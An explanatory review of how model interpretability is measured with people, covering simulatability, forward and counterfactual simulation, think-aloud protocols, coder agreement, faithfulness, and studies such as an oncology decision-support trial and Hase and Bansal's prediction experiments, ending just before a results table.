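# Measuring model interpretability with people: think-aloud studies, simulatability, accuracy, speed and task completion

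## What it means to measure interpretability through people

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a machine-learning model does with its inputs and why it produces a particular output. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Because this definition depends on human understanding, the natural way to measure interpretability is to test what people can do with a model. Researchers record what people say while they work with a model, ask them to predict its outputs, time them, and check whether they complete a task.

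Most research on explainable AI, which develops methods for explaining models, does not test its explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of all the papers) contained such a test. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed papers that included a user study without mentioning it in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested with users, but they argue that even a tenfold error would only bring the share to 7%. Of the 128 studies, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more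 than whether participants found the explanation explainable.

### A loan model with three inputs

A model is a function that a learning algorithm has fitted to many pairs of inputs and known outputs. The model can then produce an output for an input that was not among those pairs. Researchers call that output a prediction, whether or not it concerns the future.

Take a bank that decides on loans with a model of three inputs: the applicant's debt ratio (debts as a percentage of the credit available), the number of late payments, and the average age of the applicant's accounts in years. The inputs are realistic. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models on features of this kind. The weights are fictional:

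score = 100 − debt ratio − 15 × late payments + 5 × account age

A score of 60 or more gives the output "approve", and anything lower gives "refuse".

| Applicant | Debt ratio | Late payments | Account age | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2 | 4 years | 50 | refuse |
| B | 40% | 1 | 4 years | 65 | approve |
| C | 35% | 2 | 4 years | 55 | refuse |
| D | 30% | 2 | 4 years | 60 | approve |

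An explanation is any information offered to help a person understand the model's behaviour. For applicant A, it could be the formula itself, or a statement that two late payments and a high debt ratio outweighed four years of history. It could also be a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed, such as −40 for the debt ratio, −30 for the late payments and +20 for the age of the accounts. Anyone can read these contributions off this model's formula, but not off the millions of parameters in a neural network, so methods such as LIME estimate them by fitting a simple linear formula to the network's behaviour near one input. For a language model, the explanation is often a paragraph that the model itself generated.

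### Two senses of simulatability

Lipton gives the strictest account of what it takes to understand a whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He calls this property simulatability. The loan model has it, because a person can work out its prediction with two multiplications, three additions or subtractions and a comparison.

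Lipton disputes the common assumption that simple kinds of model are simulatable by nature and that neural networks are not. If the loan formula had 10,000 inputs instead of three, it would still be linear, using only multiplication and addition, but nobody would finish the sum in a working day. Decision trees, which sort an input through a chain of yes-or-no questions, fail in a different way. A tree twenty questions deep can have over a million end points, although any single applicant passes through only twenty questions. A person could trace one applicant's path in a minute or two but could not take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one that depends on the size of the model and one that depends on the computation behind a single prediction. By either measure, a sprawling tree or a very long formula could be less transparent than a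 compact neural network. He concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but reckons that the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between a minute and a week.

Experiments on simulatability usually test whether people can predict a model's behaviour, and rarely ask them to work through its calculations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) calls a model simulatable when a person can predict what it will do on new inputs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) bases its account of understanding on this definition. It holds that people understand the rules a model uses if they can apply those rules and get its output right, so participants must learn to "predict the predictor". They can use any method that works. A clerk who has watched two hundred loan decisions may predict most new cases correctly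 with a rough rule such as "three late payments, refuse", without ever working out the model's weights.

A model can satisfy one sense and not the other. A large neural network fails Lipton's test for every person, yet its behaviour over some range of inputs may be easy to predict. The behavioural sense has become the working definition because it yields a score. Participants have to predict the model's output, not whether applicant A would in fact repay the loan. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) explicitly told participants to guess the model's answer and set aside their own view of the right answer.

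In recent papers the term has shifted a little further, from describing the model to describing the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the degree to which explanations help someone predict a model's outputs, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it similarly. How predictable a model is and how much an explanation helps are separate quantities, so it is clearer to call the first "simulatability" and the second "simulation gain".

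### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim divided interpretability evaluation into three levels, a scheme later work still uses. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, a bank's loan officers would handle applications using the model and its explanations, and the researcher would count their errors or check whether they spotted discrimination they had otherwise missed. Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose a demanding comparison with how well explanations written by other people help with the same task. This level tests the system in its intended use, but it is slow and expensive because it takes experts' time.

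Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified version of the real task. Students or online volunteers could predict the loan model's outputs without deciding on any loans. Researchers can recruit more participants for less money and study general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure. However, success on the simplified task, called a proxy task, may not carry over to the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim list as an open problem what a simplified task must preserve for its results to be meaningful in the application.

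The third level, functionally grounded evaluation, involves no human participants. The researcher picks a measurable property, such as the number of inputs or the depth of a tree, and uses it as a substitute for interpretability. By such a measure, a model with three weights would count as more interpretable than one with 10,000. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model being evaluated, but they also allow it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. A claim at this level therefore depends on earlier human studies, and because those are rare, it often lacks support.

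Doshi-Velez and Kim's general rule is that the type of evaluation should match the claim. Someone who claims that an explanation helps loan officers needs to test it with loan officers, or at least on a closely related task.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three human-grounded experiments. The simplest is a forced choice, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. The other two are simulation tests. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For applicant A, the person would look at the three inputs and answer "refuse".

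In this original form, the explanation can reveal the answer. If it consists of the contributions −40, −30 and +20, a person who knows the starting value and the threshold can work out the answer with simple arithmetic. Hase and Bansal note that many explanation methods make the task trivial in this way, and they test people on different cases from the ones those people studied with explanations.

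In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim framed it, a person is given an input, the model's output and an explanation, and has to find what would need to change for the model to produce a different, desired output. Refused applicants have the same question. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes one who wants to understand the decision in order to strengthen the next application. For applicant A, several changes would each be a right answer: one fewer late payment, a debt ratio of 30%, or two more years of account history.

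Most later experiments reverse the question. Hase and Bansal show people an edited input and ask for the model's output on it. They say they depart from the original proposal because their version is easier to run at scale than one that solicits creative answers. In the loan example, the participant learns that the model refused applicant A and then predicts its decision at a debt ratio of 35%. The model still refuses, as applicant C shows. Hong and Roth use this form, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives it as the definition of counterfactual simulation, which is the best way to read the term in current work. Some work still uses the older form. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, describe a questionnaire about a neural network that flags students who game a tutoring program. Participants choose, from a list of edits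 to a student's record, the one that would flip the network's label.

Scores from the two forms are not comparable. To find a change that flips the output, a person needs some idea of which way each input pushes it and how strongly. When the task is to predict the output after a given change, random guessing is right half the time if there are two possible outputs, and participants can do well by repeating the original answer if the edits are small.

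### What each measure can answer

**Verbal reports** show what a person believes the model is doing. In a think-aloud protocol, participants say what they are thinking as they work, and the researcher analyses the transcript. For example, a participant might predict the loan model fairly well but remark that "it's against young people". Her remark would reveal that she has mistaken the effect of account age for that of the applicant's own age, which her score would not show.

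**Prediction accuracy** is the share of the model's outputs that a person predicts correctly. It measures whether the person can anticipate the model, but not how they do it.

**Response time** measures how long people take to reach an understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that someone making a decision at a hospital bedside has little time to study an explanation, while a scientist with a large dataset may have days. Time is hard to interpret on its own, however. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) treats time spent on an explanation as a sign of both engagement and mental effort, and a designer would usually want more engagement but less effort. One study covered by *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) timed how long people took to agree or disagree with a system, and cautioned that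 this does not measure performance.

**Task completion** is whether, or how often, a person reaches the goal, such as making a correct lending decision or finding a fault in the formula. It comes closest to what users want from an explanation, but it combines the effects of the person's skill, the model's quality and the explanation's help. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that user studies often disagree with one another, and this mixing of effects may be part of the reason.

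None of these numbers means much without a baseline, a condition in which people do the same task without the explanation. Suppose participants predict the loan model correctly 78% of the time with explanations. If the bank refuses three applicants in four, someone who always answers "refuse" scores 75%. If participants without explanations reach 70%, the simulation gain is 78 − 70 = 8 percentage points, which is the part of the score that can be credited to the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the same subtraction in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, with language models in place of human participants.

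A gain from a few dozen people could also be luck, so studies report a 95% confidence interval, a range of values around the result. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the range the same way each time, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. *ExCritique* (2026) compares a visual interface for evaluating AI-generated explanations with a baseline tool. Participants flagged on average 0.75 more potential problems with the new interface, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.47. This interval barely excludes zero, so the true benefit could be close to nothing. Participants also looked at 0.69 more examples on average, with an interval from −0.71 to 2.09. This interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no difference, although they do not prove that there is none. One participant also described a learning effect that the averages do not show: finding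 the problematic examples took a while to learn and was easy afterwards.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be good. It is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose the bank's letter to applicant A gives low income as the reason for the decision. That explanation is plausible because the reason sounds sensible, but unfaithful because the model has no income input.

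An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Lipton describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. An explanation that reported this would be faithful, but most readers would take it for a mistake. The pattern was real, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. Pinto and Paquette treat an explanation that is faithful but implausible as evidence of a problem in the model, so explanations that people dislike can still be useful.

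Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about the opposite case, an explanation that is persuasive but wrong about the model. Their example is a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts. Researchers can check some aspects of faithfulness without participants. If a method produces the same explanation after they replace the model's weights with random numbers, the method was not explaining the model.

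Asking people whether an explanation is good therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers disagree about whether a correct prediction of the model's output is better evidence than a favourable opinion. Pinto and Paquette treat success at forward simulation as a direct measure of faithfulness, while Poché and colleagues treat simulatability as a measure of usefulness, which they distinguish from faithfulness.

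## Think-aloud studies: what people say while they use a model

Psychologists developed the think-aloud protocol to study reasoning, and usability testers adopted it in the early 1980s. Explainable AI researchers use it mainly to find out how people interpret explanations. A participant who sees the contributions for applicant A in the loan example might say, "minus forty for debt, so there's a forty per cent chance they won't pay". She has mistaken a contribution to the score for a probability, although she may still correctly predict that the model will refuse the loan.

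### How a session runs

Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023), in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, describe their procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish. They tested software that estimates the chance of a patient's lung cancer returning after treatment, to learn what oncologists thought of the explanation attached to each estimate.

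People's prior knowledge affects what they see in a chart, so participants should resemble the people who will use the system. Anjara and colleagues invited 20 oncologists with at least five years of specialist training and experience with the hospital's electronic records system, which the software would eventually be added to. Eleven agreed, and the researchers later excluded one who had helped to develop the model. An oncologist outside the study chose two patients for the tasks, one straightforward and one complex.

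Participants then have to learn to think aloud, because people easily slip into explaining themselves. The oncologists practised by saying what had gone through their minds when they chose their shoes that morning. The researchers accepted "It is raining outside, so I should not wear white shoes" as a thought. They did not want an oncologist to say she had picked brown shoes because rain would not mark them, since that analyses a thought after the fact.

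The researcher says as little as possible during the task. Anjara and colleagues asked only "Can you tell me what you are thinking?" when a new display appeared, and reminded people to keep talking if they fell silent. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, which compares explanations for a model that predicts whether patients need hospital care, the researcher does not speak until the clinician has been silent for about ten seconds. More specific questions give information away. If the researcher asks, "Did you notice that the score uses over a thousand patients?", an oncologist who had missed this now knows it, and the researcher won't find out that she had missed it.

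The language of the session may also affect what people say. The two clinicians who thought aloud for *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* spoke their native Italian. Anjara and colleagues held most of their sessions with Spanish-speaking doctors in English, though two doctors chose to answer in Spanish. They acknowledge that working in a second language may have kept participants from saying everything they thought.

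Software now produces the first draft of most transcripts. The Italian team used a commercial tool that also adds timestamps. For *XAI-FUNGI* (2024), a dataset of interviews about a model that classifies mushrooms, Microsoft Teams transcribed the Polish speech automatically. The researchers then corrected the terminology by hand and identified the speakers in the in-person sessions. Such errors are especially harmful in a study of explanations, because one wrong feature name can make a correct reading look like a mistake.

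### From transcript to themes

To analyse a transcript, researchers attach short labels, called codes, to stretches of speech and then group the codes into broader themes. They can take the codes from a theory or develop them from what participants said (inductive coding). *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services* uses very fine-grained coding. The researchers split the speech into sentences or clauses and marked every object mentioned, such as a patient or an assessment tool. They then recorded how each clause related those objects, and finally labelled the reasoning step the clinician was taking.

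Two people can read the same remark differently, so researchers often have two coders work independently and then measure their agreement. Suppose two coders go through 100 utterances from sessions with the loan model and mark each as "misreads the explanation" or "does not". They agree on 80. That sounds high, but if each coder marks half the utterances as misreadings, they would agree on about 50 even if both marked at random: 25 where both say yes and 25 where both say no. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

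kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 0 means that the coders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance lowers the score most when a code is rare. If each coder finds 5 misreadings in 100 utterances, and only 2 of these are found by both, they agree on 94 utterances. They would agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only about 0.37.

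In Choi and Arguello's *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking* (2026), two researchers applied 21 codes to written answers from 44 people. Kappa was above 0.80 for ten codes, between 0.60 and 0.80 for another ten, and lower for the last. Choi and Arguello describe values above 0.80 as almost perfect agreement. On their scale, the worked example above, at exactly 0.6, falls at the top of the "moderate" band.

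Not every team calculates a measure of agreement between coders. In the lung cancer study, two researchers independently annotated half the transcripts, agreed on a coding strategy with a senior colleague, and then coded everything together, returning to the context to settle disagreements. Joint coding may well produce better judgements, but it doesn't let readers calculate agreement. Even a high kappa doesn't guarantee that the codes are correct, because two coders with the same training can misunderstand a doctor in the same way.

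### Why spoken thoughts count as data

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) supplied the theory behind think-aloud studies. Psychologists at the time distrusted anything resembling introspection, the old practice of asking trained observers to describe their own minds, yet they accepted a participant's spoken "yes" or spoken solution as hard evidence. Ericsson and Simon argued that researchers needed a theory of how people produce verbal reports, just as a physicist who weighs things needs at least a basic theory of the balance.

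Their theory starts from short-term memory, which holds the few items (perhaps four) a person is attending to. People can voice those items, but not processes that never pass through short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report the intermediate product 315, because they have to hold on to it. Someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves 7 and has no steps to report. With practice, the intermediate steps of a skill also stop passing through short-term memory. An expert who dismisses an explanation at a glance may therefore have little to say about why, while a beginner who struggles with it produces a detailed transcript.

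Ericsson and Simon divide verbal reports into three levels. At Level 1, people speak thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they put something non-verbal into words, such as the shape of a chart. At Level 3, they do extra work to speak, selecting thoughts of a certain kind, describing things they would not normally notice, or giving reasons. The theory predicts that talking at the first two levels slows thinking slightly but does not change its course. Level 3 reports can change the thinking, because people must attend to information they would otherwise ignore.

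In concurrent thinking aloud, people speak while they work. In retrospective thinking aloud, they do the task in silence and then report what they thought, often while watching a recording of themselves. A report made straight afterwards can still draw on short-term memory. After a long series of similar cases, the cases blur together in memory, and people asked "How did you do these tasks?" may answer with a general theory of their own behaviour. Ericsson and Simon also rank questions by how much an answer proves. Participants might say yes for many reasons when asked whether they used a particular subgoal, but if they mention it unprompted while working, the remark is much harder to explain unless they really had the subgoal in mind.

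### The objection from Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had played a part.

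In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, the students almost never mentioned the pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall the words. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes seem plausible, as an outside observer would. Their explanations are correct when the real cause also seems plausible, even though they have not observed that cause at work.

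Researchers who want to know why a doctor distrusts a model can't rely on the reasons she gives. She might say she rejected an estimate because the sample was too small, since that is a respectable reason, when the colour of the display or her previous patient had actually made her distrust it.

Nisbett and Wilson's position is closer to Ericsson and Simon's than their reputations suggest, although Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, took the two as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence concerns questions asked seconds or minutes after a response, and they say that people might still report accurately in other conditions, for example if someone interrupted them in the middle of the process. They also admit that some participants may have denied a true influence to avoid looking foolish. Ericsson and Simon accept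 that the reports were inaccurate, and explain that people were asked for information they had never attended to, so they had to infer an answer.

The central question is which remarks a researcher should treat as evidence. If a doctor says "This patient had a different operation" while reading the screen, that is good evidence that she noticed the operation. If she says "I don't trust it because the patients aren't comparable" in answer to a question at the end, she is giving her own explanation of her distrust, which may be wrong. Neither remark reveals influences she was unaware of. The dispute did not lead to much further testing. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no empirical research programme was continuing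 its work.

### Whether talking changes the task

If thinking aloud changed how people used an explanation, transcripts wouldn't show how they use it in ordinary life. Three decades after the theory appeared, a meta-analysis statistically combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants to compare people who spoke while working with people who worked in silence. Plain thinking aloud had an effect on performance that was indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03, where 0 means no relationship). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. All forms of talking tended to lengthen the task. These results closely match the theory's predictions.

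Thinking aloud slows people down, by amounts that vary between studies. MeasuringU, a firm that researches usability, describes an experiment in which classic thinking aloud, limited to Levels 1 and 2, took about 37% longer than silence, and a relaxed form that allowed Level 3 took about 85% longer. The relaxed form always came in the second session, so the order may partly explain the difference. In the firm's own studies, summarised in *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud*, the increase was about 20%. Thinking aloud had a negligible effect on completion rates in most of them and lowered ratings of ease and confidence by about 5%. Researchers who want to know how quickly people understand an explanation should therefore time them in silence, or at least have every group they compare think aloud.

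Retrospective reports avoid slowing people down during the task. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) combined studies that compared the two methods. Across nine comparisons, people took longer over the task when they talked during it, by 0.43 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.64). In one of these comparisons, they averaged 26.1 minutes when talking during the task and 21.5 minutes when reporting afterwards. Task success and the number of usability problems found did not differ significantly. Retrospective sessions can take much longer overall, because participants do the task and then go through it again. In a test of a healthcare system, they averaged 87 minutes, against 50 for concurrent sessions. Hertzum lists the shorter total time of concurrent sessions among the main differences, but the pooled estimate rests on only six comparisons,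 and its confidence interval includes zero.

Retrospective reports can also be fairly accurate when people give them immediately after a task. Hertzum describes an eye-tracking study that compared what people later said they had looked at with their recorded eye movements. The two matched for 88% of the screen elements people mentioned. In another 9% of mentions, people inserted an element they hadn't looked at between ones they had, and the remaining 3% were fabrications. The study supports people's reports of what they looked at, but it doesn't address Nisbett and Wilson's question of what influenced them.

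Many explanations are charts or heat maps, and Hertzum cites individual studies in which even classic thinking aloud harmed performance on spatial tasks. The meta-analysis found no harm after accounting for whether a task was mainly visual, so the exceptions may depend on the particular task. Practice also often departs from the theory. *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry* reports a 2018 survey of 197 usability professionals, 169 of whom used the method. Of those 169, 61% almost never gave participants a practice session, 78% prompted them with questions, and 80% explicitly asked for feelings. Only 7% asked for nothing beyond what came to mind naturally. Most of them therefore used the kind of thinking aloud that the meta-analysis found to change performance.

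Suppose one group sees the loan model's explanations and justifies each prediction aloud, while another group sees no explanations and works silently. If the first group predicts better, some of the gain may come from the talking. A fair comparison requires both groups to justify their predictions aloud, though doing so may still help more when there is an explanation to discuss.

Participants report that thinking aloud has mixed effects. Choi and Arguello asked 44 university employees to think aloud while they spent 30 minutes searching the web and taking notes on the link between gut bacteria and health. The moderator only reminded them to keep talking. Afterwards, seven said that speaking took extra time, eight said it divided their attention, and five said it helped them focus. Three felt self-conscious, and one of them admitted taking the research more seriously to avoid sounding stupid.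 Participants gave these explanations of their own behaviour after the fact, so Nisbett and Wilson's doubts fully apply.

### Ten oncologists and a relapse score

Anjara and colleagues tested a model trained on the records of 1,348 patients with early-stage lung cancer. Its predictions were right for 68% of the 200 patients held back for testing. To explain each prediction, the screen showed the details of a few earlier patients who had most influenced it, next to the patient's risk score. For the straightforward case, the oncologists first saw only the score, a 61% chance of relapse, then the explanation as well. For the complex case, they saw both together. The sessions took 13 to 18 minutes. At the end, the researchers asked five two-way questions, such as whether the system was confusing, and two about whether the doctors would use or recommend it.

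The researchers grouped the remarks into five themes. The first was what they called the gap between concept and execution. The doctors liked the idea of the system but doubted that this version could deliver it. Seven of the ten said that the explanation confused or misled them, and only three understood that the other patients on the screen were influential examples. One asked what purpose including "another case" served.

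The second theme, manifestation of process, concerns whether the display conveyed that a model had learned from data. Although the screen showed that the score was based on over 1,000 patients, several oncologists thought it came from a comparison with the two or three patients they could see, and one objected that nobody could predict relapse from so small a sample. Others thought the system was merely repeating the medical record. One complained that the table contained information she had given to the system herself, when she wanted the factors that raised the risk.

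Under credibility, the third theme, the explanation raised trust in some cases and lowered it in others. Some participants found a score alone insufficient and were reassured to see that there was data behind it. In the complex case, one rejected the prediction because the example patient had received different treatment and surgery. On usefulness, the fourth theme, four of the ten found the system useful as it stood, six could not see it fitting into their working day, and one thought it better suited to research than to the clinic. The last theme, which the researchers named "frozen vs. dynamic", concerned a feature the system lacked. Several doctors wanted to change the treatment on the screen and watch the risk change, as they could with a breast cancer calculator they already knew.

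The misreading of the sample size is the most telling result, because it could easily have gone unnoticed in a score. An oncologist who believes that the model compared her patient with two others could still predict that it would give a high risk for an advanced tumour. Her distrust would also look like a reasonable response to a weak model, when she had actually misunderstood what the examples were. The developers concluded that the display must state the size of the patient group, how they selected it, and how accurate the model is. None of these requirements had come up in earlier meetings with clinicians, and Anjara and colleagues say that the sessions were more useful than several months of such meetings. They were assessing their own project, but the specific omissions they list make the claim believable.

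The study cannot establish how common the misreading is. Seven of the ten doctors were confused, which would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40% to 90% if they had been a random sample of all oncologists. But they worked in one department, met regularly and may have discussed the system with one another. The researchers judged after six sessions that they had reached saturation, the point at which further sessions stop producing new themes. Saturation helps to show that a list of problems is reasonably complete for this group, but it does not measure how many people have each problem.

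The cause of the confusion is just as uncertain. Every participant saw the same displays in the same order, and no second group saw a different kind of explanation. The confusion appeared when the explanation did, which suggests a link, but the examples, the crowded layout or the strain of reading in a second language could each have caused it. To separate these causes, the researchers would have had to randomly assign doctors to different versions and count the misreadings in each group.

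### Thirty-nine people and a mushroom classifier

The *XAI-FUNGI* interviews cover a wider range of people. Researchers at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków chose 39 participants from 149 candidates: 13 experts on fungi, 8 students of computing and related fields, and 18 students of the humanities and social sciences. The model classified mushrooms as edible or inedible with about 99.97% accuracy on its dataset. Participants worked through 14 slides that explained the model with feature attributions (including LIME), rules ("if these conditions hold, the model predicts edible"), and counterfactuals, which are changes to a mushroom that would flip the prediction.

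In interviews held between January and March 2024, participants first answered 17 questions about the individual explanations and tried to classify three mushrooms using what they had learned. They then ranked the slides by usefulness and removed those they thought unnecessary. Finally, they suggested improvements. By Ericsson and Simon's standards, much of this goes beyond thinking aloud, because asking a set question about a chart directs attention to it. Someone who answers correctly might have skipped the chart if no one had asked about it.

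The main advantage of *XAI-FUNGI* over the lung cancer study is that its material is published. It includes the transcripts with passages tagged by the slide under discussion, the results of the thematic analysis, and the slides themselves. Other researchers can code the transcripts again and see whether they find the same themes, which is a stronger check than a kappa between two colleagues. They can also compare the three groups to look for misreadings that expertise in fungi prevents and those that training in data prevents, though with only eight computing students, any difference in frequency would be very uncertain.

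Published materials also let a reader trace a misreading to its source. One slide showed a chart of SHAP values, a kind of feature attribution, with a note correctly explaining that points to the right of zero push the model towards "poisonous" and points to the left push it towards "edible". But according to the paper's description, the legend also presented zero as the boundary between features of significant and minor importance, which is incorrect. A participant who dismissed everything to the left of zero as unimportant would have been following the legend. Without the slide, a coder reading the transcript would probably blame the participant or the SHAP method.

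### Drawing out a person's picture of the model

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. The oncologist who thought that the score came from two patients had a wrong mental model. Researchers elicit mental models, meaning they get people to express them, in order to compare them with the real system. Think-aloud sessions do this indirectly, since people voice parts of their mental model as they use it. Researchers can also directly ask participants to explain the system in their own words, draw how information flows through it, sort cards showing its features by importance, or say what it would do in a new case. The ordering task in the mushroom interviews was modelled on card sorting, but participants sorted explanations instead of a mushroom's features.

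Direct questions about a model can reveal something about what a participant believes about it, even if she works out her answers on the spot. Ericsson and Simon regard requests for general accounts, and questions about what someone would do in a hypothetical situation, as poor evidence of how that person thinks. But a researcher who asks "What would the model decide if this applicant had one fewer late payment?" wants to know the participant's beliefs about the model. The question can also create the belief it is meant to measure. A participant who had never considered late payments may invent a rule when asked, and the researcher will record it as part of her mental model.

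Concrete questions reduce that risk. Ericsson and Simon describe a technique from applied psychology in which interviewers asked returning combat pilots to recall one occasion of severe disorientation, then describe what they had seen, heard or felt. With the loan model, an interviewer could show the participant applicant C's case and ask her to talk through what the model will do and which figures matter, before asking anything about the model in general. If her general account then contradicts what she did with applicant C, what she did is the better guide to how she will use the system.

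The strongest reason to collect speech alongside any test is that people can reach right answers from a wrong mental model. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) demonstrates this with a reasoning test unrelated to AI. Researchers usually score such tests by assuming that people who answer correctly have reflected and that people who give the tempting wrong answer have not. In two studies, a total of 201 participants thought aloud as they answered. Most correct answers involved reflection, but some did not, and the scores alone could not have distinguished them. With a sample that large, researchers can also begin to count how often a right answer comes from the wrong process, which is why some who study explanations now record speech and prediction scores from the same participants.

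## Tests of whether people can predict a model's output

A careless prediction test can measure something other than people's understanding of the model, such as their own skill at the model's task. Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to avoid the mistakes they saw in earlier tests, and it is still the clearest example of how to run such a test.

### The four phases

Participants had to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with about 81% accuracy. The other classified people as earning more than $50,000 a year or not, with about 83% accuracy. Its input was tabular data, meaning records with the same named fields for every person, like the loan applications.

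The forward test ran as follows:

1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output but no explanation.
2. They put the examples away and predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They went back to the same 16 examples, which now came with explanations of the outputs.
4. They put the examples away again and predicted the outputs on the same inputs as in phase 2.

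The counterfactual test had only two rounds. In the first, participants saw a set of inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs, and predicted the model's output on an edited version of each input. In the second, they repeated this with explanations of the original outputs. In both tests, the simulation gain compares the last round with the first.

Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five features with their weights. Anchor gave a rule under which the model was very likely to give the same output. For one review, the rule was that the text contained the word "bittersweet". The prototype method used a network that classifies an input by its similarity to stored typical cases, and showed the most similar case. The decision boundary method showed a short series of edits that would flip the output. The composite method combined the other four.

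### The four controls

Hase and Bansal kept the explanations from giving away the answers by asking people to predict the model's output on new inputs in the forward test and on edited inputs in the counterfactual test. They did this because LIME's explanations include the probability that the model assigned to its output.

Hase and Bansal also compared people's predictions with a baseline in which participants had seen examples without explanations. People learn something about a model from such examples, and the first round of predictions measures this. Hase and Bansal attribute any later improvement to the explanations alone, which goes slightly too far, because by the last round of the forward test participants had also studied the examples twice and already thought about each test input once. A group that repeated the phases without explanations would have shown the effect of repetition.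 That effect was probably small, since accuracy in the forward test fell slightly with three of the five methods.

The third control was to use equal numbers of test items that the model got right and wrong. Suppose a model classifies film reviews with 90% accuracy. Someone who can tell a positive review from a negative one, but knows nothing about the model, could label 100 reviews correctly and match the model on about 90 of them, so she would seem to understand it very well. If the researcher instead picks 50 reviews that the model classified correctly and 50 that it got wrong, the same strategy scores 50%, the same as guessing.

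Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the model had classified half of each correctly, so someone who always answered "positive" would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, they chose edits that left the model's output unchanged half the time, so people gained nothing by repeating the original output. They checked beforehand that participants understood the balancing.

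Testing people on equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs makes the score harder to apply to ordinary use. Suppose a participant predicts 90% of the model's correct outputs and 50% of its incorrect ones. Her balanced score is 70%, but if the model is 90% accurate in practice, she would predict 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of its outputs. The balanced score is still better evidence of what she knows about the model itself.

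Finally, participants had to answer every item. If people can skip items, an explanation that covers very few inputs can produce a high score. Someone with a narrow rule might answer 10 items out of 100 and get 9 right, for 90% accuracy. If she also had to guess the other 90 and got about half of them right, her accuracy would fall to about 54%.

### What the explanations changed

Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics took part in person. Ten came back for a second test with new data and a different method. In total, there were 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. The table gives the simulation gain in percentage points with the margin of its 95% confidence interval. The first two columns of results split the predictions by type of data, and the last two split the same predictions by type of test.

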